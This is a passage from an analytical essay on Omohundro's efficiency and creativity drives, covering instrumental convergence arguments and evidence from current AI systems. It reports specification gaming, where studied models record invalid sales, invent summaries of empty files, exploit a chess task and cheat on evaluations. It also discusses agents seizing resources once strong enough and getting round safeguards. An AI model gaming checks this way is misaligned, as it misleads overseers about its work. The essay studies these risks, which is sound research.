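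Curiosity is a more promising explanation for why an agent would pursue art. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, applies Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity to art. In this theory, good art connects patterns that the observer had thought unrelated. The connection is surprising at first, then becomes familiar and eventually boring. An agent rewarded for compression progress might therefore seek out music or compose it. But somebody has to give the agent that reward, so its interest in music would come from a primary goal.

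An agent also needs the ability to make art that people care about. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes artistic from scientific creativity on this ground, arguing that transformative art would take a deep understanding of human culture, its history and its changing emotions, as well as cognitive power. A capable chess robot could presumably acquire this understanding, but it lacks a motive to do so.

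Omohundro himself gave a reason for doubt eight weeks after the Summit. He listed the loss of human values among the dangers of AI and nanotechnology, particularly if more efficient agents can take over less efficient ones. He said that art, music, love, beauty and religion matter to people but aren't necessarily economically efficient.

A small difference in how much agents reinvest could lead to a large difference in their resources. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and whatever they reinvest doubles each year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its resources on music every year. After ten years, the first has 1,024 times what it started with and the second has about 357 times. After 30 years, the second agent holds only 4% of their combined resources. This may not matter to the second agent if the law protects its property, which is partly why Omohundro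 wanted a kind of constitution for humans and AIs. Without one, the first agent could take everything the second has.

His two statements are consistent, since an agent might discover that music serves its goals and still compete less well than agents with no use for music. But they give little reason to expect creativity to make machines more human. An agent whose utility function values music will make it, and the creativity drive may lead it to invent new kinds, but any other agent will make music only when that is the best available way to achieve its other goals. Omohundro was right that these behaviours "can arise" from creativity, but whether they do depends mostly on the agent's primary goals.

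### The robber outside the ten-foot line

In 2012 Omohundro set creativity aside as less troublesome than the other drives. But the same chapter describes a robot that is penalized for coming within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from just outside that distance. The robot has found a new subgoal that increases its utility, which is what Omohundro meant by creativity in 2007.

Suppose the robot values its plans as follows, in chess wins:

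| Plan | Wins from the money | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't rob anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rob people at the machine | 50 | 200 | −150 |
| Rob people from 11 feet away | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Hire a robber | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The penalty rules out one plan, so the robot chooses the next best. Making the penalty ten times larger would change nothing. But if the robot had found only the first two plans, the penalty would have worked and the robot would not have robbed anyone. The robot has the same goal of getting money in both cases, and the safeguard fails only when the robot searches widely enough to find a way around it.

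Omohundro observes in the chapter that designers can describe the behaviour they want much more easily than they can anticipate every behaviour they don't want. Anticipating unwanted behaviour gets harder as the robot gets more inventive, because designers can't forbid a method they haven't imagined.

The 2012 definition makes this problem hard to see. Robbery belongs under acquisition, however original the method, because it brings in new resources. Likewise, a clever way to disable an off switch belongs under self-protection. The inventions left under creativity look less troublesome because those that seize resources or resist control are classified elsewhere.

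It made sense for Omohundro to begin with the drives that supply dangerous motives. Inventiveness doesn't give the robot a reason to rob anyone, and a robot with better goals could use it to cure diseases. He also saw a lack of creativity as a real drawback, because tightly constrained systems can't respond creatively to unexpected situations. But a designer who wants to know whether a safeguard will hold also needs to know how widely the system will search for alternatives.

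Hughes and colleagues treat this kind of search as a safety problem in its own right. They warn that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often lack a well-defined objective that people could adjust. People also have to understand a new invention to judge whether it is safe, which gets harder as inventions become more complex. Hughes and colleagues also list the risk of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal statement of its task in a way nobody intended, as the robot does from 11 feet away.

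### Creativity or just a wider search?

A rational agent compares all its available actions and takes the best, so it isn't obvious what a creativity drive adds. With unlimited computing power, the robot wouldn't need to look for new strategies, because its calculation would already include every possible one. Omohundro made a similar point about AI in general in his November talk, saying that a machine with no computational limits could interpret a picture by trying every possible input to a graphics program until one produced that picture.

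Real agents can examine only a small fraction of their possible plans. If the robot has 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, it has about ten trillion possible plans. If it has time to examine a million, it examines one in ten million. A plan may look creative to an observer simply because the robot searched where people don't usually look.

Creativity can still count as a drive, because Omohundro never claimed that each drive needs its own mechanism. Self-protection also comes from planning, when the robot foresees that someone will unplug it. The more serious difficulty is that the drives overlap. Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that three of the four involve novelty, since the efficiency drive leads an agent to seek new algorithms and methods and the acquisition drive leads it to seek new resources. They link self-preservation to novelty only indirectly. An agent that seeks something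 new is therefore not necessarily acting on the creativity drive.

The creativity drive is still distinctive because the agent is willing to use resources to look for options it can't yet describe. A planner whose only goal is to finish its present task can stop when it finds a good enough plan. In the search example, the robot already has a method that works, but it gives up 100 units of utility to look for a better one. The resource balance principle also applies to this decision, so the robot should search until another hour of searching would add no more expected utility than another hour of chess.

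Creativity is therefore best understood as planning applied to the agent's own list of options, and it doesn't require a separate motive. It does add the prediction that an agent should search more for new options if it expects to run for a long time, if many machines can use the result, or if its present methods leave a lot of room for improvement. A robot that plays noughts and crosses has no reason to look for better moves, because perfect play is known, though it might look for new ways to get more games.

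An inventive agent also has reason to keep its options open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that research on power-seeking has added "optionality" to Bostrom's list of instrumental values, meaning that an agent tries to reach and stay in states from which it could still achieve more future goals. An agent that expects to discover new methods doesn't know which materials or machines they will require, so it may keep things it has no present use for, including things that people need now.

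## Whether almost any goal leads to efficiency and creativity

Omohundro claims that almost any goal gives an agent reason to save resources and to look for new methods. He doesn't list the premises of this inference, but it needs at least five:

1. The agent can always serve its goal better than it does now.
2. Its resources are scarce, so it has another use for whatever it saves.
3. It will pursue the goal for a long time.
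4. It can change its methods, and it doesn't value its present ones for their own sake.
5. The change costs less than it gains.

The fifth premise does most of the work, and the other four are mainly reasons to expect it to hold. Let *p* be the chance that a change succeeds, *g* the utility it adds each time the agent uses it, *n* the number of uses, and *c* the cost. The change is worthwhile when

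$$p\,g\,n>c$$

For a search routine the agent has already tested, *p* is close to 1. For a method nobody has found, it may be tiny.

### Goals for which the inference fails

A one-off task makes *n* small. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to enhance its mind or develop advanced technology first, because doing so would delay the delivery. If Sia needs half an hour to find a route that is five minutes quicker, the search is worthwhile only if Sia expects to make more than six deliveries. Even for a single delivery, though, Sia should take the shortest route it already knows.

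An agent with a bounded goal may still have a reason to keep using resources. A robot that wants exactly 32 paperclips can't do better than 32, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that it could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32. If it starts out 99% sure and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check adds 0.9 percentage points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the robot had nothing else to do and didn't count checking as a loss, it would never stop. If it counted each check as a loss of 0.05 points, it would stop after two. So a bounded goal removes the incentive to use more resources only if the agent also counts effort as a loss.

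Some goals are to do an activity for its own sake. A person who knits for pleasure has no use for a machine that knits faster. A chess robot that valued working out moves with its present program would likewise reject a better program. It might still want cheaper electricity, since that would let it spend more hours working out moves.

Bostrom lists reasons why even an agent with no rivals might not develop a technology. The agent might have no use for the technology, care little about the distant future, have a final value that forbids developing it, fear that rebels would use it, or have made a binding promise not to develop it.

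It also isn't obvious what serving a goal "better" means. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports dangerous convergence. The chess robot avoids much of this difficulty because its goal is measured by its expected number of wins, but many goals stated in words have no such measure.

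### A universe of regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. It models an agent in a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

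Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what the agent will do in a region it doesn't care about. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that produces new resources without permanently using any up, although it may need some to get started. They compare it to building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace.

The main result concerns a "cheap lunch" in a region the agent doesn't care about, whose proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. If the agent can both extract these resources and carry out the plan that uses them, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region.

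They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If a valued region of eight 0s is next to an unvalued region of four bits, an agent that leaves the unvalued region alone has to burn four valued bits to flip the other four, and ends with four 1s. If it burns the four unvalued bits first, it ends with six.

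The toy universe models acquiring and consuming resources, but it can't represent efficiency, because burning one bit always powers one flip. The general model can, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares let it represent a technology as another resource that makes new actions available. For example, we could add a device that doubles the energy from every bit the agent burns afterwards. If the device takes one unit of energy to build, the agent should build it, because it will then end with seven 1s instead of six. If it takes four units, the agent would end with only five and should not build it. The model therefore yields an efficiency drive only when the improvement gains more energy than it uses, which is the condition in the fifth premise.

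The model can't produce a creativity drive, because the agent starts with a complete list of feasible plans and has no new ones to discover. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real agent could have such a list. They suggest that a model of agents with limited computing power might reveal further incentives, such as to acquire computing power, learn mathematical facts that are hard to compute, and become more rational. The model also can't represent goals about how an outcome is reached, because utility depends only on the outcome itself.

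An agent in this model may still take other people's resources when it has plenty. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with abundant resources elsewhere, the agent would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

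### Does avoiding exploitation make an agent want resources?

This model assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to come to do this because inconsistent preferences leave them open to exploitation. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that an agent could be consistent and still have no interest in resources. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument with the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

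A utility function can rank whole histories instead of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks the resulting history above every other. The driver with circular preferences, for instance, may like driving in circles, in which case the fuel isn't wasted. A robot that twitches forever is also consistent if it values twitching most, and it has little use for a faster algorithm. Omohundro therefore needs the further premise that the agent cares about outcomes to get from consistency to the drives.

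Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She thinks the pressure towards consistency also pushes systems to become goal-directed, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

The best reason to agree with her, I think, has to do with training, though it goes beyond consistency.

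A developer who trains a chess program rewards wins, and a program that shuffles its pieces in circles loses to one that doesn't. A preference for some particular history would survive this training only if it also happened to produce wins. Customers choosing between products also select for results. This supplies the missing premise for machines that people train and select by results, but not for every possible mind.

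There is also some doubt about how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Bostrom notes that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and may save effort by not correcting them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) doubts that optimisation must turn agents into expected-utility maximisers, citing critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. The efficiency drive depends less on this pressure than Omohundro's argument for rationality does, because a slow routine uses up a chess program's time on every move, whether or not anybody is trying to exploit the program.

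### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants that Sia maximises expected utility and asks what follows if we know nothing about its desires. He assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia desires it, and imagines drawing these numbers at random. Every outcome has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the numbers are independent of one another.

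In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to develop a better technology. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when Sia has more options or later choices to consider.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. An option with one certain outcome is more often the best available (and more often the worst). For example, suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

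In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. If there are five prizes and Sia knows what they are, there is a one-in-five chance that the first is its favourite, so it will wait 80% of the time. The bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia may well choose to play Russian roulette, because the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round leads to the same choice again.

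None of these biases amounts to an efficiency drive. Gallow finds no general tendency towards better technology or a better mind, and suspects there may be a slight tendency against both, because the results of such improvements are hard to predict. Two of his biases conflict over creativity, since a search for new methods may give Sia more choices later but also leaves more to chance. In an online discussion of a decision with this conflict, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

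How much this damages Omohundro's case depends on whether random desires are a sensible stand-in for "almost any goal". Two futures in which the chess robot wins 1,000 games might differ only in the search routine it used. Under Gallow's assumptions, the values of these futures are unrelated, so the robot might strongly prefer one to the other. Nearly every random desire is therefore partly a desire about methods, so the fourth premise fails, but nobody would want to build a robot with such desires.

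Gallow asks people who reject his way of sampling desires what they would use instead. The challenge is fair, because "almost any goal" means nothing until someone says how to count goals. Omohundro could reply that he means the goals people have practical reasons to build into machines. That would make his claim much more plausible, but also much narrower than it sounds.

### Replies and further doubts from 2025 and 2026

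Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis by comparing what an agent could bring about from different positions. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing time might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to reach it.

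An efficiency improvement comes close to adding possibilities without removing any, if the robot has already spent the resources needed to make it. The robot can do everything it did before and has energy left over. Information that takes no resources to get also adds possibilities without removing any, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But a search uses resources that the robot could have used to play chess, so it removes some possibilities while adding others.

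Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for agents whose goals are unknown. With four possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leave the rest at a sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should take the first option, since it can avoid the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one of the four should take the second, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third. A similar difference in goals may separate agents that refine a reliable method from agents that gamble on a breakthrough.

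Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both object to the step from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will pursue it". An agent with several goals doesn't sacrifice all the others to pursue one. Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him, but that he won't try to earn it because he values his time more. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

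Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which requires a much stronger premise than efficiency or creativity does. His point about multiple goals also weakens the case for efficiency less than the case for acquisition. An agent with ten goals has to divide its resources among them, and it can put anything it saves toward whichever goal needs it most. Some of those goals may rule out particular savings, such as skipping a safety check, but they don't give the agent a reason to waste resources.

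Gallow's objection about trade-offs is harder to answer. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid his assumption of random desires, or any other distribution over goals, by reasoning from what an agent needs to persist. But it concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. An agent may have a reason to improve a routine but a much stronger reason to get on with its work.

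Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the third premise is less certain, because an agent that may soon want something else has less reason to invest in methods that serve its present goal.

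### Waser's ethical attractor

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, used the same style of argument to reach a hopeful conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote his 2008 claim that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning that intelligent systems will tend to become ethical whatever their initial goals. He reasons that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. On this view, an efficient machine would rather buy chess books than steal them.

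Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade is the best way to get what the agent wants. Suppose trading with people earns the robot 100 wins a year, while trying to take everything they own would earn it 300 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The robot should trade as long as its chance of success is below one in three. If it became strong enough to exceed that chance, it would have reason to stop trading even though its goal was the same. Bostrom similarly warns against relying on instrumental reasons for good behaviour, since they can disappear when the agent's situation changes. Waser's argument is reasonable for machines roughly as powerful as the people around them, but it is a poor guarantee for much stronger ones.

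### Can a chess program leave the board?

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's description of existing AI programs as goal-seeking. It argues that only the programmers have goals, though it accepts talk of programs' goals as a convenience. The more serious objection is that a program can examine only the possibilities in its search space. A chess program's goal is defined only over chess positions and moves, so the program can't consider stealing computing time or hurting an opponent, and more computing power would only let it search more positions and moves.

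This is correct about an ordinary chess program, and it undermines Omohundro's warning if the warning is about such programs. The fourth premise fails because the program can't change its own code. Like AlphaGo, it may still find surprising moves, but only within the game.

The post concedes that a system may behave dangerously when its search space includes actions outside the game. For example, a military drone that can identify and kill people might kill its opponent if someone taught it chess. The author thinks this begs the question, because the designers made the dangerous actions available. But designers now have ordinary commercial reasons to allow a wide range of actions. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a person states an objective in words, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. If such an agent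 can write and run code, it may be able to change its own methods, even if nobody planned for that.

### Why efficiency needs less than creativity

A modest version of the case for efficiency holds up against most of these objections. It requires an agent that cares about outcomes, has another use for what it saves, and can find savings worth more than the resources needed to achieve them. The goal needn't be unlimited, and the agent needn't live long if the saving is immediate, as when Sia takes the shorter of two known routes. Larger improvements need repeated use to be worthwhile, but people build many machines to repeat the same task. When these conditions hold, Omohundro's "almost any" is about right, although the drive may often be too weak to matter.

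For creativity, the agent must also have some reason to believe that a better method exists and that it can find it, and it must be able to withstand failure. As in the earlier search example, that usually means having plenty of work ahead of it. None of the formal work supports a general tendency to spend resources on such searches. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent already knows every plan, the biases Gallow describes conflict, and Tarsney's clearest result covers information that takes no resources to get. A more accurate claim is that many goals lead to creativity when the agent has a long future, a lot of room for improvement and a fair chance of success.

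The two drives can favour opposite changes. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. This is efficient because the animal no longer has to feed tissue it doesn't need, but it will never look for a better rock.

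## Evidence for the two drives in AI systems

Omohundro's efficiency and creativity drives are subgoals that a system forms for itself. A system might save resources or find a new strategy because somebody asked it to, because training gave it the habit, or because it worked out that doing so would help it achieve something else. Only the last of these is a drive in Omohundro's sense. AI systems now discover faster algorithms and prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't, but these abilities aren't enough to confirm either drive.

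Suppose the chess robot starts using a faster search routine. If its owner asked for one, the robot has shown an ability. If its developers rewarded short searches during training, and it now keeps its searches short even when it has hours left on its clock, it has a habit. If nobody mentioned speed and the robot rewrote the routine to win more games, it acted on the efficiency drive.

The faster routine looks the same in each case, but an observer could tell the cases apart by changing the circumstances. Suppose the robot has ten games left and no clock, so extra speed gains it nothing. A robot that sought speed as a subgoal would stop working on it. A robot with a habit of looking for faster routines would still search briefly, and one with only the ability to find them would never have started without being asked. Training may have shaped all three, so the observer has to check whether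 the robot's search for speed depends on how much speed helps.

### Faster programs on request

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeated trial:

1. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score any candidate automatically.
2. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, reads some earlier candidates with their scores and proposes changes.
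3. The system runs the changed program, scores it and stores it in a database.
4. The next round draws on the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes 49. Programs can multiply larger grids by splitting them into blocks within blocks and applying the method at each level, so the saving grows with the size of the grid. For a 256 × 256 grid, the number of multiplications falls by about 8%, from 5.76 million to 5.31 million.

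Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up its own computing. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it sped up FlashAttention, a routine inside many language models, by up to 32.5%.

Novikov and colleagues point out that any improvement to such components is highly valuable because they run repeatedly over a long period. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument for the efficiency drive, but Google's engineers, not AlphaEvolve, acted on it by choosing what to improve.

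Users even choose the subgoals. Someone who wants a dense packing of spheres can have AlphaEvolve look for the packing directly or for a program that searches for packings. Novikov and colleagues call the program "only an instrumental goal" in such cases, and looking for it often works better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that specialists spent many months guiding it towards valid solutions by discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what it rewarded.

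The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to what Omohundro had in mind, because the program that does the work also rewrites itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, made of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read its own test logs, proposed a new feature for itself and wrote the code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

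The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a form of peer review. Later language models have scored far higher on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two altered versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never improved themselves further. In the other, each agent built on the most recent version, with no archive of earlier ones. Both versions did worse than the full system. The first result suggests that self-improvement makes later self-improvement easier, and the second suggests that keeping odd designs that don't yet score well can be useful.

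This is good evidence that self-improvement and exploration can be useful, as Omohundro's argument requires, but not that an agent will pursue them without being told to. The procedure tells each agent to propose an improvement to itself, and the agents can't alter the rules for keeping and choosing designs. They also don't change the underlying language model.

Several later systems follow the same approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers some of them, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while repairing a software fault. Making a new tool to help with the repair looks more like a subgoal, but Live-SWE-Agent's designers built it to revise its tools this way.

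The largest measured gains come from a test that Anthropic runs on each Claude model it releases and describes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

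Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more informative. In every case, Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test measures Claude's ability to speed up code, not whether it would do so without being asked.

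### Overthinking easy problems

Reasoning models provide some evidence of how AI systems behave when nobody asks them to be efficient. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users rarely specify how long it should be. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Many models do little to keep their reasoning short. *Don't Overthink It* (2025) notes that they often produce detailed working even for "What is 2 + 3?". *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 subject areas and on a set of hard problems. Reasoning models often used hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without improving their answers, while models that answer directly did too little thinking on the hard problems. No model got the balance right.

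Under the resource balance principle, a model with limited tokens should move them from easy problems to hard ones whenever the hard ones would benefit more. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that the best allowance within one set of maths problems ranges from 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to write disproportionately long chains of reasoning for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones.

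In other measurements, the models look more efficient. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally use more tokens on harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that three models put more effort into puzzles as complexity increased, but only up to a threshold, after which their effort fell even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving up could be efficient, since a model that is going to fail anyway wastes fewer tokens by stopping early.

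However, *OckBench* found that token use often stays high on problems that models almost never solve. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 116,200 tokens per answer and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens for each correct answer, compared with about 39,000 for the larger one.

Long working on easy questions counts against a spontaneous efficiency drive only if tokens are scarce for the model. If developers reward correct answers and ignore length, extra tokens don't reduce the reward, so an agent has no reason to save them. The long working is then wasteful for the person paying for it but not for the model's own goal, insofar as it has one.

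This defence fails when the extra thinking makes the answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows that models often reach a correct solution long before they stop, and may then revise or contradict it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six models that used 8,281 thinking tokens on average. They continued well past the point of highest measured accuracy and ended about 9 percentage points below a reference accuracy. Most later steps didn't change the answer, but those that did were increasingly likely to make it worse.

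Problem difficulty may partly explain why longer answers are less accurate, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, when the model R1-32B chose its own answer length, its accuracy fell from 54.2% for answers of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% for answers of 12,000 to 16,000. When the researchers controlled the length instead, accuracy fell almost as much, from 53.8% to 48.2%.

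Omohundro argued that extra resources can't hurt a rational agent, because it can leave them unused. These models evidently can't always do that. The most likely reason is that they can't detect when they already have the right answer. Researchers can find the best stopping point afterwards by checking the answers, but the model has to estimate it while working. The losses are therefore better evidence that the models lack an ability than that they lack a motive, but they still show that today's reasoning models fall short of the rational agents in Omohundro's argument.

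Developers can train models to be more economical. *CODA* (2026) presents a training method that matches the amount of computation to the difficulty of the question, and compares the resulting model with one of the same size trained by a method called GRPO. In one test question, a boy finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at the park, and the model has to work out how many more wrappers than caps he found. The question also includes the totals in his collection, which aren't needed. On easy questions like this, the GRPO model often restates the problem and elaborates on irrelevant details, while the CODA model typically goes straight to the calculation.

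That brevity is a habit by the test above, unless it turns out to depend on whether the model has a use for the tokens it saves. The need for special training also makes it doubtful that current models already have a strong general tendency to economise. These studies don't refute Omohundro's conditional claim, because most of them don't give the model any other use for what it saves.

### New strategies for assigned problems

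Mathematics is a good place to look for new strategies, because an unsolved problem has no known solution to copy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

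Epoch AI let each of five models try each of the 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting these, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

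| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts, on the remaining problems, all failed. The computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

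A successful attempt used only a few hundred dollars of the $44,000, and the rest was the cost of not knowing which problems were within reach. An agent deciding for itself whether to search would have to judge which ones were, and the benchmark leaves out this part of Omohundro's creativity drive. Bloom chose the problems, and Epoch AI decided to spend up to $300 on each. Astra kept working because the procedure runs until the model succeeds or reaches a limit.

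The ability itself is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The low scores also partly reflect the work of translating a proof into Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of a different Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

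Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

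Anthropic's staff chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. Each experiment was therefore a subgoal that an agent adopted because it expected the experiment to help. In another case, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines, and asked it to find out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible.

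These two cases show that current systems form subgoals of their own, an important part of Omohundro's account. They don't show a creativity drive, because the agents had been told to find something out and so didn't have to decide that looking for something new was a better use of their time than continuing with the assigned task.

Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals, though it is improving at choosing the next step. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better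 only about 20% of the time.

### Strategies that nobody intended

Specification gaming is more promising evidence for a drive because users can hardly have requested it. The system finds a strategy that they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users didn't intend it.

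Researchers built eight settings in which a model could game the specification. In one, a sales assistant can't reach its quota with valid sales, but it can record invalid ones. In another, a data-entry assistant has to summarise an article from a file that turns out to be empty, and can either report the problem or invent a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

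Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues in which reasoning models exploited the specification of a chess task. This resembles Omohundro's robot example, which he used 17 years earlier to warn that a system whose only goal is to win at chess won't necessarily limit itself to chess moves. However, the experiment used a single artificial setting, and a model can break the rules of a small test environment without being able or inclined to do something similar outside it.

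Gaming can be common enough to make a system's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores it:

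| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
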